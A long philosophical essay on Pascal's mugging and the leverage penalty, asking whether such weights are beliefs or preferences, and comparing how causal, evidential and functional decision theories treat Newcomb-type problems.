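The framework also contains a test for equal probability. If someone is indifferent between A and B, we join each to a third proposition that he likes more or less than both. If he is still indifferent between the two combinations, A and B are equally probable. Every permitted transformation preserves this equality, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally good propositions by the same amount. A transformation leaves a proposition's probability unchanged if learning that the proposition was true would be neither good nor bad news.

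This partly answers a commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* who had seen coins come up heads about half the time and asked whether treating weights as caring meant giving up the idea that such regularities mean anything. If he doesn't care how a coin lands, no transformation can change his credence of one half in heads. The freedom Jeffrey and Bolker found applies only to things that matter to him, and it is largest where the stakes are furthest from average. But caring weights in general are not restricted in this way. Clara can give any weight to any world, and we can't distinguish those weights from credences by her choices alone.

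Anna's and Clara's preferences about news reveal more than their choices do. Suppose each could learn either that the stranger's offer was genuine and had saved a million people, or that a doctor in an ordinary world had saved ten. Anna would rather hear about the million, but Clara would rather hear about the ten, because a million lives in the stranger's world count as only one life to her. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework includes such preferences in its data, so it distinguishes Anna from Clara. Nobody can test for this difference by offering them a choice, because neither can choose whether the stranger is honest.

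### What else a credence does

Anna and Clara differ most obviously in what they expect. Clara thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the offer is genuine. If it turns out to be genuine, she will be about as surprised as someone who tosses ten heads in a row, while Anna will be more surprised than someone who tosses twenty-nine in a row.

The same choice can also make sense for Anna and look reckless for Clara. Both would accept a penny today in return for losing a million dollars if the stranger's offer was genuine. Anna's risk of losing the money is one in a billion, while Clara's is one in a thousand. Clara accepts because she hardly cares what happens to her if the stranger is honest, even though she would then be the one who lost the money.

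People with different aims also share credences, as the doctor and the poisoner did. If a forecaster's probabilities expressed how much she cared about each possibility, neither of them would have much reason to consult her. Wei Dai has a partial answer, since he thinks only the *initial* weights are a matter of preference. Fixed rules determine what people should think after seeing evidence, so two people who start with similar weights can learn from each other. But he would have to explain why people who disagree about nearly everything else they value care about possible worlds in such similar proportions. Someone who thinks the weights are beliefs can say that people share them because they live in the same world, or because evolution gave them similar brains. Wei Dai could also appeal to evolution, but he could not say that the weights it gave us are true.

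Whether probabilities reflect evidence or preferences matters when people have to decide together. Broome considers a group that ranks one option above another whenever some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other. He proves that if the group's preferences are consistent, the members must all have the same probabilities. His proof assumes that each member's utilities are unbounded in both directions and sufficiently independent of everyone else's. Members who disagree about probabilities because they have seen different evidence can try to remove the conflict by sharing it. Sharing evidence won't resolve a disagreement that arises because members care about different worlds, so they can only bargain or accept the inconsistency.

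### A monk with no preferences

If someone could have credences without any preferences, credences could not simply be preferences. The philosophers Eriksson and Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side of the valley and that K2 does not. He is indifferent among all things, so he has no reason to take or refuse any bet. Yet he seems to have beliefs, and another equally indifferent monk might have different ones.

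Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, accepts that the monk refutes the view that a person's beliefs are nothing more than her present preferences, but doubts that many people ever held it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who did most to connect belief with betting, thought that the strength of a belief was a causal property, roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Suppose that, for some person, the utility of a bet that pays $1 if it rains is two-thirds of the way from the utility of getting nothing to the utility of getting $1 for certain. Ramsey's method then gives her a credence of two-thirds in rain, but on his view the belief helps to produce the preference. Savage also knew that real people could break his axioms and still have beliefs.

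Elliott also shows that the difficulty arises even if such a monk is impossible, because under most decision theories some ordinary sets of preferences fit more than one set of beliefs. His solution is to look at what someone *would* prefer if her desires were different. He imagines a robot, Robo, with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Many combinations of settings produce the same behaviour. But an engineer can work out what each belief setting does by holding one compartment fixed and trying every setting of the other, even if Robo currently desires as little as the monk does.

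This test could distinguish Anna from Clara. Suppose we left their beliefs alone and changed their desires so that each cared equally about every world. Clara would then value the stranger's offer at 1,000 lives and buy the bookmaker's ticket. Anna would still value the offer at a thousandth of a life and refuse the ticket. So there can be a fact about which of them has the lower credence, even though none of their actual choices will reveal it.

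A defender of caring weights could reply that Robo's engineer had an easy job, because the designers told him they had built in a standard decision theory and the compartments had labels. Elliott admits that human brains are messier and that we can expect at most a state that fits the role of belief well enough. If a single state in Clara's brain served as both her credence and her caring weight, there might be no fact about how much of the penalty was due to each.

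Beliefs affect more than preferences. Elliott borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which an athlete performs badly because he has little confidence that he will succeed. The athlete isn't choosing to perform badly, so his low confidence doesn't affect his performance through his preferences. Christensen concluded that defining belief by any one of its effects was suspicious.

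Elliott agrees that the other effects matter, but ranks guiding preferences highest. In his simplified model, a belief has three roles, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and a state needs at least 4 points to count as that belief. Guiding preferences is worth 3, so a state must have that role and at least one of the others. He supports this ranking with the example of a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there is one. We say that the child believes in the werewolf because we attribute the belief that explains the behaviour, even when that belief fits the evidence badly.

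By this standard, Clara's caring weight isn't a credence. It guides her choices, but what she expects and how surprised she will be depend instead on her ordinary credence of one in a thousand. If the leverage penalty works as it does for Clara, it is a value, and her belief about the stranger includes no penalty.

The argument is less decisive against Wei Dai, who was asking about the weights a reasoner has before she has observed anything. At that point she has had no experiences that could surprise her and has no performance that a lack of confidence could spoil, so there is less to distinguish a belief from a preference. But those weights also help determine what she will expect after she has made observations. If Ruth uses them to predict whether the stranger will pocket her five dollars and walk away, they function as beliefs, even if she first chose them as preferences.

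## Whether the penalty responds to evidence as a belief should

Someone who uses the leverage penalty to predict what the stranger will do is treating it as a belief, so the usual standards for beliefs apply. The penalty should change in response to new evidence and fit with the person's other beliefs, and people who have the same evidence should have no reason to disagree about it.

### The sceptic and the open sky

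In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who really believes in the penalty. She refuses a stranger's offer to save a googolplex of lives because she thinks the probability that she could do so much good is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them. A gap opens in the sky and shows him at a keyboard, where he says a green button will save everyone. People in nearby streets scream, so she knows that others see it too, but she still refuses.

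She reasons that raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, her eyes send her brain only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. Even if each were a full bit of evidence, she would fall short by a factor of about 10⁸⁵. She adds that her neurons could rearrange themselves by chance and produce the same experience, with a probability greater than one in a googolplex. Her prior therefore works much like a probability of zero.

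She does come to accept that the stranger is a Matrix Lord, but she remains certain that he won't save a googolplex of people if she pays him. Part of this doubt is reasonable. A commenter, writing in the character of another Matrix Lord, pointed out that the stranger's decision need not depend on her money. Nobody trustworthy is holding the five dollars until he delivers, nobody more powerful will make him keep his word, and he doesn't need her future business. The portal shows that he is powerful, but it is little evidence that he is honest. These reasons might justify odds of a million to one, or even a billion to one, against his keeping the promise, but not odds that no demonstration could shift.

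### Equations that are too important to believe

In Yudkowsky's second story, the sceptic's evidence comes from physics research, not from a stranger whose motives she could doubt. A colleague at her physics institute shows her some simple equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. She works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex of people. We could prevent this by destroying ourselves first, so the equations imply that we can affect a googolplex of lives. She concludes that the equations must be wrong.

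A colleague asks the sceptic whether the effects of her actions on the future might cancel out, to about the googolth decimal place. She can't see how they could. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so each must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over what happens later. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only reduces its exponent, which is a googol, by 13.

One commenter objected that physicists don't judge theories this way. If they did, they would have had to reject relativity, which stops countless future people from reaching the stars, and Archimedes's law of buoyancy, which made ocean trade and naval war possible. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is easy to believe because it implies a *lack* of leverage. For Archimedes, affecting ten billion people carries a penalty of only about 33 bits, and watching something float in a bathtub provides far more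 evidence than that. Evidence could easily overcome even the prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ for being an Earthling, so the penalty is a problem for ordinary science only when a theory implies absurdly large numbers.

The sceptic may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from her own prior. The penalty applies to the claim that she can affect a googolplex of people, and the equations are only part of that claim. Suppose that, before applying the penalty, she gives one chance in a trillion that the equations are wrong, one in a thousand that humanity is bound to die out before it can use dark energy, and one in a thousand that she is in a simulation where her choices affect nobody outside. The penalty all but eliminates the remaining possibility, that the equations are right and she can affect the future they allow. Nearly all her credence is then split about equally between extinction and simulation, and the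 chance that the equations are wrong rises only to about one in two billion.

She can therefore keep the physics, but she has to believe, because of equations about dark energy, that humanity is doomed or that she is in a simulation. A belief should have consequences for other beliefs, but these consequences are hard to accept, and they would remove her reason to prevent the war that might destroy us.

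### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that someone who applies the leverage penalty can act on the portal without believing the stranger. Suppose the stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and she gives his claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. She would have put the chance of seeing the sky open that day at less than one in a billion, so she counts the portal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 10⁹. Her new probability is 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying this by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so she hands over five dollars while telling the stranger that he is almost certainly lying.

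Her response is proportional to the evidence. If the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives and opened the same portal, the offer would still be worth a billion lives to her. Yudkowsky thought this response less stupid than ignoring the portal, but also "a bit suspicious", because she pays while claiming a probability of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 that her money does any good. The portal has led her to pay, but it has barely changed her expectations, and she would still predict that nobody will be saved.

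The calculation also leaves out the complexity penalty, which Yudkowsky wanted to combine with the leverage penalty. If the stranger's story takes 1,100 bits to specify, its prior falls by a further factor of about 10³³¹. The expected gain after the portal opens is then about 10⁻³²² lives, so she should keep her money. For the offer to match a charity that saves a thousandth of a life with five dollars, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10³²⁸. No spectacle could provide that, because the chance of hallucinating one is much greater than one in 10³²⁸. The combined prior therefore restores the problem of a sceptic who refuses even after seeing the sky open.

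Commenters offered less peculiar reasons to pay. One suggested that a stranger who can open the sky might do a smaller good in return, such as saving a billion lives, even if his promise was false. Another said he would pay because if he was dreaming, drugged or mad, he wouldn't really lose five dollars. Someone replied that what you do while deluded could affect whether you recover. Both reasons to pay depend on thinking that the stranger has unusual powers or that the money is imaginary, and a person can believe either without giving any weight to a probability of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3.

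### When the prior itself looks wrong

Yudkowsky thought that if the sky really opened, he would pay for a different reason. He would conclude that he had probably been wrong to give the stranger's story such a low probability, and he would listen carefully to whatever the stranger had to say.

Yudkowsky argues that if you see strong evidence for a claim to which you gave a minuscule prior, the evidence is probably weaker than it looks or you miscalculated the prior. Suppose you assign a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and then see evidence that favours it by ten billion to one. An ordinary update leaves the claim at 10⁻⁹⁰. But if your priors were well calibrated, evidence this strong for something false should turn up only about once in ten billion trials. An agent who faced one such trial a day would wait ten billion days on average to see it. A commenter objected that a game of Risk produces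 a wildly improbable sequence of dice rolls, and the players have excellent evidence that it happened. Yudkowsky answered that his rule is for claims singled out in advance. If a player had written down the whole sequence before the game, the others would be right to question the dice.

The stranger replies by asking Yudkowsky only to imagine the sky opening. Yudkowsky admits that he would take the story seriously if that happened, although nothing he could see in a lifetime would have a likelihood ratio above about 10 to the power of 10²⁶. The stranger infers that Yudkowsky's prior for the story must already be at least one over that number. Even a probability that small, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, easily justifies paying five dollars now, without any such evidence.

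Yudkowsky refuses and admits that he is being inconsistent. His defence is that he is not logically omniscient, meaning that he can't see everything his assumptions imply. Suppose he accepts some mathematical axioms and gives a theorem X a probability of 50 per cent. Someone then shows him a lemma Y, which plainly seems to follow from the axioms and to imply X. He now gives "X and Y" a probability of 90 per cent. Since "X and Y" can't be more probable than X alone, he raises X to 91 per cent. He has learned more about what his axioms imply without changing them.

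In the same way, seeing the sky open would be a sign that he had gone wrong somewhere, but imagining it is not, because he can imagine it equally well whether or not his reasoning is sound. An accountant has a reason to check her addition if she finds that the bank's figures don't match hers, but not if she only imagines a mismatch.

The accountant already knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, however, and her confidence in her figures should allow for this. The same rule causes trouble for Yudkowsky. For any claim and any possible evidence,

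P(claim) ≥ P(evidence) × P(claim, given the evidence).

Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will see the sky open, and that if he did, he would give the stranger's promise a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. His present credence in the promise should then be at least 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻¹². If the stranger promises a googolplex of lives, multiplying by 10⁻¹² makes no practical difference, and he should pay. He can avoid this conclusion only by setting his present credence without accounting for how seeing the sky open would change his mind.

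A person with limited time to think may have to live with some inconsistency of this kind. But the amount of evidence it takes to change someone's mind is a good guide to what she believes. If the portal would persuade her, she never thought the claim was as unlikely as one in a googolplex, whatever number she announced. So her earlier refusal must have another explanation, such as a habit of ignoring chances as small as 10⁻¹².

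Other commenters doubted that the revision was as unusual as Yudkowsky made it sound. One compared it to becoming more confident in a theorem after learning its proof, which nobody would call inconsistent. The comparison explains why the change is reasonable once the evidence has arrived, but not why the possibility of it has no effect beforehand. Yudkowsky also conceded that he hadn't properly specified how the revision would work, and said the same was true of nearly all work on reasoning without logical omniscience.

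He had proposed his prior partly for use in an AI, and the critic had a further objection to that use. Such an AI would give an infinitesimal probability to a real miracle and a much higher one to false information from its sensors. The critic asked why it wouldn't modify itself in advance to treat every apparent miracle as a hallucination. By its current beliefs this would be an improvement, but it would make the AI behave like the sceptic in the first story.

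### How much a single observation can show

The sceptic says that she can't receive enough bits of evidence to overcome her prior. A commenter pointed out that probability theory doesn't limit the strength of evidence by the number of bits received. If she gives the next bit a probability of only 1/3↑↑↑3 of being a zero, while the stranger's story predicts a zero, then a single zero would make the story credible. Seeing a hole in the sky would also overcome her prior if she had given it a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 assuming the story was false.

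The commenter is right about the mathematics and didn't claim that these would be sensible probabilities. Her evidence is limited by how confidently she can predict what she will see if the stranger is lying. Others replied that such certainty would be crazy, since people hallucinate, and light and sound could in principle combine by chance to look and sound exactly like a Matrix Lord. Someone who had seen nothing but ones all her life still shouldn't give a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing a zero next. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of a zero after *n* ones at 1 in *n* + 2. After a century of ones at a million a second, that is about one in 3 × 10¹⁵, so a zero could provide at most about 51 bits of evidence.

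Yudkowsky's own limit rests on an assumption of this kind, that each bit has at least one chance in a trillion of being an error, so each bit can favour a hypothesis by at most about a trillion to one. Over a century, the maximum likelihood ratio is then about 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹⁶. This is far below the "absurdly" generous 10 to the power of 10²⁶ that he allowed, and both are negligible next to a googolplex.

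Another commenter thought the portal could persuade her by eliminating the alternatives. Suppose one ordinary explanation has a probability of 60 per cent and another 30 per cent. If the opening in the sky rules out both, the strange explanations that remain must share all the probability, however little they had before. This is correct, but the remaining explanations include dreams and hallucinations, which had a far higher prior than one in a googolplex.

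### What a policy of paying would encourage

A reader who replied to Yudkowsky in 2017 also refuses to pay the stranger before the sky opens and pays afterwards, but he explains the difference without a leverage penalty, which he considers a crude hack. Even at the start, he thinks the chance that the stranger is a Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex. After the portal appears, he still thinks he is more likely to be dreaming, hypnotised or mad.

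He thinks the main change is in what a policy of paying would encourage. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their money to someone with a gun. If people paid strangers for telling stories about vast numbers of lives, liars would tell more of them, and they could claim a larger number as easily as a smaller one. But opening the sky must cost more than five dollars, and anyone who could do it would have easier ways to get money. A policy of paying only people who can open the sky wouldn't attract ordinary frauds.

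A critic replied that, without a leverage penalty, a few more frauds on Earth are trivial beside even a minute chance of saving a googolplex of people. The reader answered that his policy also has effects elsewhere, since people in other worlds who reason as he does will make the same choice, and the Matrix Lords may too. Like Yudkowsky, he also accepted that his probabilities before and after the portal would be inconsistent. Someone else doubted that frauds would appear at all, since hardly anyone tries this trick, and thought the worry would at most justify limiting how often and how much you pay.

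The argument about incentives explains why a costly demonstration should count for more than a large number. But once it has to appeal to vast effects in other worlds, it works only if there is reason to think those effects favour refusing, and it is hard to see what that reason would be. It also leaves open how likely the stranger's promise is to be true, which the leverage penalty was meant to settle.

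### The people on the street

Suppose bystanders overhear the offer. They can't save anyone, so the leverage penalty doesn't seem to apply to them, and a commenter asked whether they may think the stranger is probably honest. He imagined a few of them stepping forward to intervene and calmer bystanders holding them back, because anyone who intervenes gains leverage and so divides the chance of success by 3↑↑↑3.

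If the penalty depends only on one's own power to act, an onlooker's credence in the stranger's claim would have to collapse as she reaches for her wallet, though she has learned nothing new about the stranger. She and the sceptic could also share all their evidence, agree about what it shows, and still assign probabilities that differ by a factor of 3↑↑↑3. Beliefs about the same stranger shouldn't differ this way.

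A second commenter replied that the problem was a good reason to treat the penalty as a special case of a penalty for *location*, and thought this was roughly what Hanson had originally suggested. Standing next to someone with enormous leverage is nearly as rare as having it. Suppose that across all of reality there are G genuine offers and F false ones, each with 20 onlookers. The odds that an offer is genuine are G to F for the person who receives it and 20G to 20F for an onlooker, which are the same odds.

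Likewise, the neighbours of Catherine, the lottery winner on the planet full of pranksters, have no more reason than she does to trust the man who asks for her identity card.

Lotteries also show how the sceptic could refuse to change her mind and still hold a real belief. Someone who wins an ordinary lottery at odds of ten million to one can check her ticket. If she has one chance in a million of misreading it each time, two independent checks favour a win by a trillion to one and leave her almost certain that she won. In a lottery with a googolplex of tickets, people who dream that they have won would vastly outnumber the winner, and no amount of checking could show the winner that she wasn't dreaming too. Every player, even the winner, should therefore believe that she has lost. If the stranger's world is like this lottery, a belief that no evidence can shift is the right one to have,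 but the sceptic can't be nearly sure enough that the world is like this.

A commenter added that the argument doesn't depend on the sceptic's leverage, because the stranger is also only one person among 3↑↑↑3 and so, by the same reasoning, should doubt that the green button in front of him does anything.

In another form of the problem, someone asks an AI whether a random person should accept such an offer. The critic who raised this case thought that, on Hanson's approach, the AI would advise the person to accept but would refuse the same offer itself, which seems to break a basic rule of rationality. The location reading gives a better answer if the AI considers everyone who would have the experience of receiving such an offer. Nearly all of them face a liar or are deluded, so the AI should advise them to refuse and should refuse such offers itself.

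### The same cases under other rules

Ruth's threshold rule lets her credence follow the evidence. If she starts with a credence of one in 10²⁰ and the portal has a likelihood ratio of 10⁹, she ends with one in 10¹¹, which is still below her threshold of one in a million, so she refuses. Evidence with a ratio of more than about 10¹⁴ would take her over the threshold, and she would then count the whole googolplex and give the stranger everything she owns. Her response is therefore abrupt, unlike Yudkowsky's proportional one. But she can say in advance that a sufficiently impressive miracle would convince her. The credence this gives her now is too small to affect her choice, so she doesn't have to pay the stranger because of a miracle she has only imagined.

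She can also accept the dark-energy equations as readily as anyone else. If her own chance of changing the distant future is one in ten trillion, she ignores it. The onlookers can share her credence, and any who have the same threshold would make the same choice with their own wallets.

Clara applies the penalty to how much she cares about a world, so she too believes what the evidence supports. Suppose she cares about a world only a googolplexth as much if she can decide the fate of a googolplex people there. The expected value of the stranger's offer to her, measured in lives, then equals her credence that it is genuine. She pays once that credence passes about one in a thousand, because the offer then beats an ordinary charity. The onlookers can agree with her about the stranger while giving his world a different weight. But an onlooker who takes out her wallet must suddenly care far less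 about everyone in that world, which is strange if she took it out to help them.

Clara, more strangely still, agrees with her colleague that the equations are almost certainly true and expects every new telescope reading to confirm them. But she gives almost no weight to anything that happens if they are true, so she wouldn't spend any money on a machine that works only if the equations are right.

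## Whether causal graphs describe the world or serve the decision

To decide whether to pay for anything, Clara needs both credences and a view about what her money would change. Decision theorists often represent such a view with a causal graph. Yudkowsky's worry rested on the principle that maps ideally correspond to territories, and a reader of *Pascal's Muggle* used causal graphs to question it. The reader thought the principle was a very strong heuristic, but that Yudkowsky relied on it too heavily. In the reader's view, a map corresponds to a relationship between the territory and the map-maker's utility function. The reader argued that the nodes of a causal graph are probabilistic, so they belong to maps rather than territories and depend partly on what the map-maker wants.

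No one in the thread answered with an argument. The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning given, because a variable can have a probability and still stand for something in the world, as rain does in a weather forecast. But the conclusion might be right for other reasons. If even a causal graph depends partly on the chooser's aims, it is less obvious that a prior must be independent of them.

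### What an arrow adds to a correlation

Each node in these graphs is a variable, such as whether someone smokes, with arrows to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to use such a graph to predict the result of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. We delete every arrow into the variable, give it the chosen value, and recalculate only its direct and indirect effects. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y after an intervention that makes x true. This can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where x happens to be true.

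Suppose a gene makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In a population of 1,000, half have the gene:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| No gene | 100 | 5 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 125 | 500 | 50 |

A quarter of the smokers get cancer, but only a tenth of the non-smokers. The graph has one arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. If we make someone smoke, we delete the first arrow, so her smoking no longer tells us anything about her genes, and she has the same even chance of carrying the gene as anyone else:

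P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

Making her abstain also gives 0.175. Someone in this imaginary world who enjoys smoking therefore has no reason to give it up.

Causal decision theory evaluates acts with the second kind of probability. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind, and so recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had done. It seems to advise against smoking here. Its defenders reply that if the gene works by giving people an urge to smoke, someone who feels the urge already has her evidence about the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Among people with the gene, 30 per cent get cancer whether they smoke or not.

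Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that the smoking problem is confused, and offer a different problem that this reply doesn't solve. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. A predictor who is always honest and always right sends you a letter saying that he sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying would prove that you have no termites. An evidential agent therefore pays, however well she knows her own motives, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

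### Evidence that the arrows are in the world

The smoking table also fits a different graph, in which smoking damages a gene and the damaged gene causes cancer. The arrows then run from smoking to the gene and from the gene to cancer, and every number in the table could be the same. But no arrow now runs into smoking, so an intervention on smoking removes no arrows, and making someone smoke raises her risk from 10 to 25 per cent. The two graphs therefore lead to different decisions about whether to smoke, even though they fit the same frequencies.

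In "Causal Laws and Effective Strategies" (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the example of an insurance company for teachers, which had told her that its policyholders lived longer, on average, than people insured with ordinary commercial companies. Buying one of its policies is still not an effective way to live longer. Cartwright argued that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective and that correlations could not account for it. She concluded that there must be causal laws in addition to laws about which things occur together.

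In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward explained what such causal claims mean. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is any process, with or without human involvement, that takes control of X and affects Y only through X, without being correlated with Y's other causes. A falling branch that moves a barometer's needle would count, and since this wouldn't bring on a storm, the barometer's reading doesn't cause storms. Woodward defines interventions using the idea of a cause, so he doesn't claim to explain causation in terms of something else, but he does explain how a causal claim can be false.

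An experiment could distinguish the two smoking graphs. If we assigned people to smoke or abstain by coin toss, the first graph implies that about 17.5 per cent of each group would get cancer, and the second implies 25 per cent of the smokers and 10 per cent of the others. A tobacco company and a health ministry would get the same result. The forum post *Cartographic Processes* looks for a general account of this kind of matching, in which the answers to counterfactual questions about a causal map correspond to something in a causal territory. It aims to explain the role of probabilities in this without appealing to infinitely long runs of trials or to an agent outside the world, but offers only an informal conjecture.

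### Causes from a chooser's standpoint

The main difficulty for this view comes from physics. In a 1912 lecture, "On the Notion of Cause", Bertrand Russell called the law of causality a relic of a bygone age. He pointed out that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy don't use the idea of cause. When two bodies attract each other, the equations relate their positions and speeds at different times, but neither body and neither moment appears in them as the cause. An astronomer can use this year's orbit to calculate last year's as easily as next year's. If the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, it is unclear where the arrows in a causal graph could come from.

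Cartwright agreed with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from laws like these, but she concluded that there must be other laws, while he concluded that science can do without causes. The philosopher Huw Price argues that causation is real enough but reflects the standpoint of an agent. Someone making a decision treats her own act as open, the past as fixed, and the future as what she might affect. For Price, calling one thing a cause of another roughly means that it would be a way for an agent to bring the other about. He argues that creatures whose sense of past and future was the reverse of ours would draw their causal arrows in the opposite direction, and that neither they nor we would be making a mistake about physics.

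Price and Peter Menzies had earlier compared causes to colours. Tomatoes are red because of how they look to people with normal eyesight, but it is still a fact that they are red, and wishing they were blue doesn't change it. The comparison limits what the reader of *Pascal's Muggle* can take from this view, because if Price is right, the arrows depend on there being someone who chooses, but not on what she wants. The tobacco company and the health ministry both act to affect the future, so they should draw the same arrows.

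What people want affects the choice of nodes more directly, just as Ruth's values could decide which questions her map should answer but not the answers. The essay *Maps, narratives, and abstraction* (2008) likewise separates a map's accuracy from how well it serves its users. A tax official might add the price of cigarettes to the smoking graph, while a doctor might leave it out, and both graphs can be correct about what they include.

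This freedom is harmless when predicting the effects of an act, but it matters if a penalty depends on the number of nodes, as the leverage penalty does when Yudkowsky states it for causal graphs. One commenter tried to extend Hanson's argument by counting whatever structures the observer cares about, which would have made the penalty depend explicitly on her values. The reply was that counting all causal nodes already covered this. But Ruth could draw the stranger's offer with only three nodes, for whether she pays, whether he is honest, and how many people survive. The last node can take the value of a googolplex, and the graph is adequate for her decision. She gets a googolplex of nodes only if she draws each survivor separately. The penalty can match the world only if the world has a finest division into causal elements, like the program steps in Yudkowsky's multiverse. The reader who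 raised the objection suspected a confusion here too, between dividing reality-fluid among territories and dividing it among maps.

### A prediction that depends on the chooser

So far, causal and evidential decision theorists could agree about what the world contains. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, makes it harder to say which graph is correct. Ruth sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She can take both or only the closed one. Before she chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time either predicts that she will take only the closed box and puts $1 million in it, or predicts that she will take both and leaves it empty. Nothing Ruth does can change what is in the box.

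On the usual causal graph, Ruth's character affects both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the closed box. Intervening on her choice deletes the arrow from her character to that choice, so the chance that the box is full stays at some value *p* whatever she does. Taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more.

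Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, and its successor, functional decision theory, add a node for the output of Ruth's decision procedure. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and aims and returns an act. Arrows run from this node to Ruth's choice and to the prediction, because the predictor reached her forecast by working out what the same function would return. If V is the value of the outcome, causal decision theory chooses the act *a* that maximises

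E(V | do(act = *a*)),

and functional decision theory chooses the *a* that maximises

E(V | do(output of the procedure = *a*)).

Setting the output now changes the prediction too:

| Graph | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice cut off from the prediction | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Node for the procedure's output | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |

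Evidential decision theory gives the same two figures as the second row, since people who take one box nearly always find it full. The theories differ in the other cases. The graph has no arrow from Ruth's decision procedure to her genes or to the termites, so a functional decision theorist smokes and ignores the letter, but still takes only one box.

The usual causal graph doesn't show this difference. Renaming the variables in the graph for Newcomb's problem turns it into the graph for smoking, with the gene in place of Ruth's character and cancer in place of an empty box. Yudkowsky argued that the two problems must differ somewhere, because even a causal decision theorist treats them differently if she can commit herself in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor made the forecast, since this would very probably cause the predictor to put $1 million in it, but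 she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this wouldn't change her genes.

The argument shows that the predictor responds to Ruth in a way that a gene doesn't. But the causal theorist can include that response in her graph by drawing an arrow from the earlier commitment to the prediction. The theorist disagrees only about what Ruth should do once the prediction is made and no commitment is in place.

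### What the extra node could match

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the new node with calculators. Suppose two working calculators, on opposite sides of the globe, are adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7336, you can be almost sure that the other does too, though neither affects the other. Aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would build machines that gave the same answer, so the match doesn't require a shared history. But if both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one here would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the dependence on a shared function subjunctive dependence, and they count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of it.

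This gives the node something in the world to match. If we enter a different sum into both calculators, their displays will change together, but their colours won't. Similarly, a predictor who models Ruth's reasoning would have made a different forecast about someone who reasoned differently. But a predictor can be accurate without modelling her reasoning. The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor might rely on nationality, if Scots mostly took one box and the English mostly took two. Then no arrow runs from Ruth's procedure to the prediction, and functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Ruth can't work out which graph to use just from knowing that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. She would have to find out how the predictor works, so a graph with the extra node can be wrong about the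 world, as a graph of smoking can.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if it means the opposite on the foreign one, and nothing inside the machines determines what the sign means. A defender can reply that the prediction doesn't depend on settling this, because anyone who knows the rule can infer either display from the other. This is a good reply for the calculators, but it is less clear how similar a predictor's rough model of Ruth must be to her actual reasoning before they count as sharing a function, and about $1 million may depend on the answer.

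The other main objection is to the intervention. If Ruth's procedure returns "one box" when given her beliefs and aims, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 and 1,048 necessarily make 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to ask what would happen if the same function, given the same input, returned something else. Since that is impossible, critics say the question has no factual answer. On David Lewis's standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its first part does. If there are no such worlds, the counterfactual is true whatever its second part is. It is then true both that the closed box would have been empty if the function had returned "both" and that it would have been full, which doesn't help Ruth decide. Woodward's account doesn't help either, since no process, human or natural, could alter a mathematical fact.

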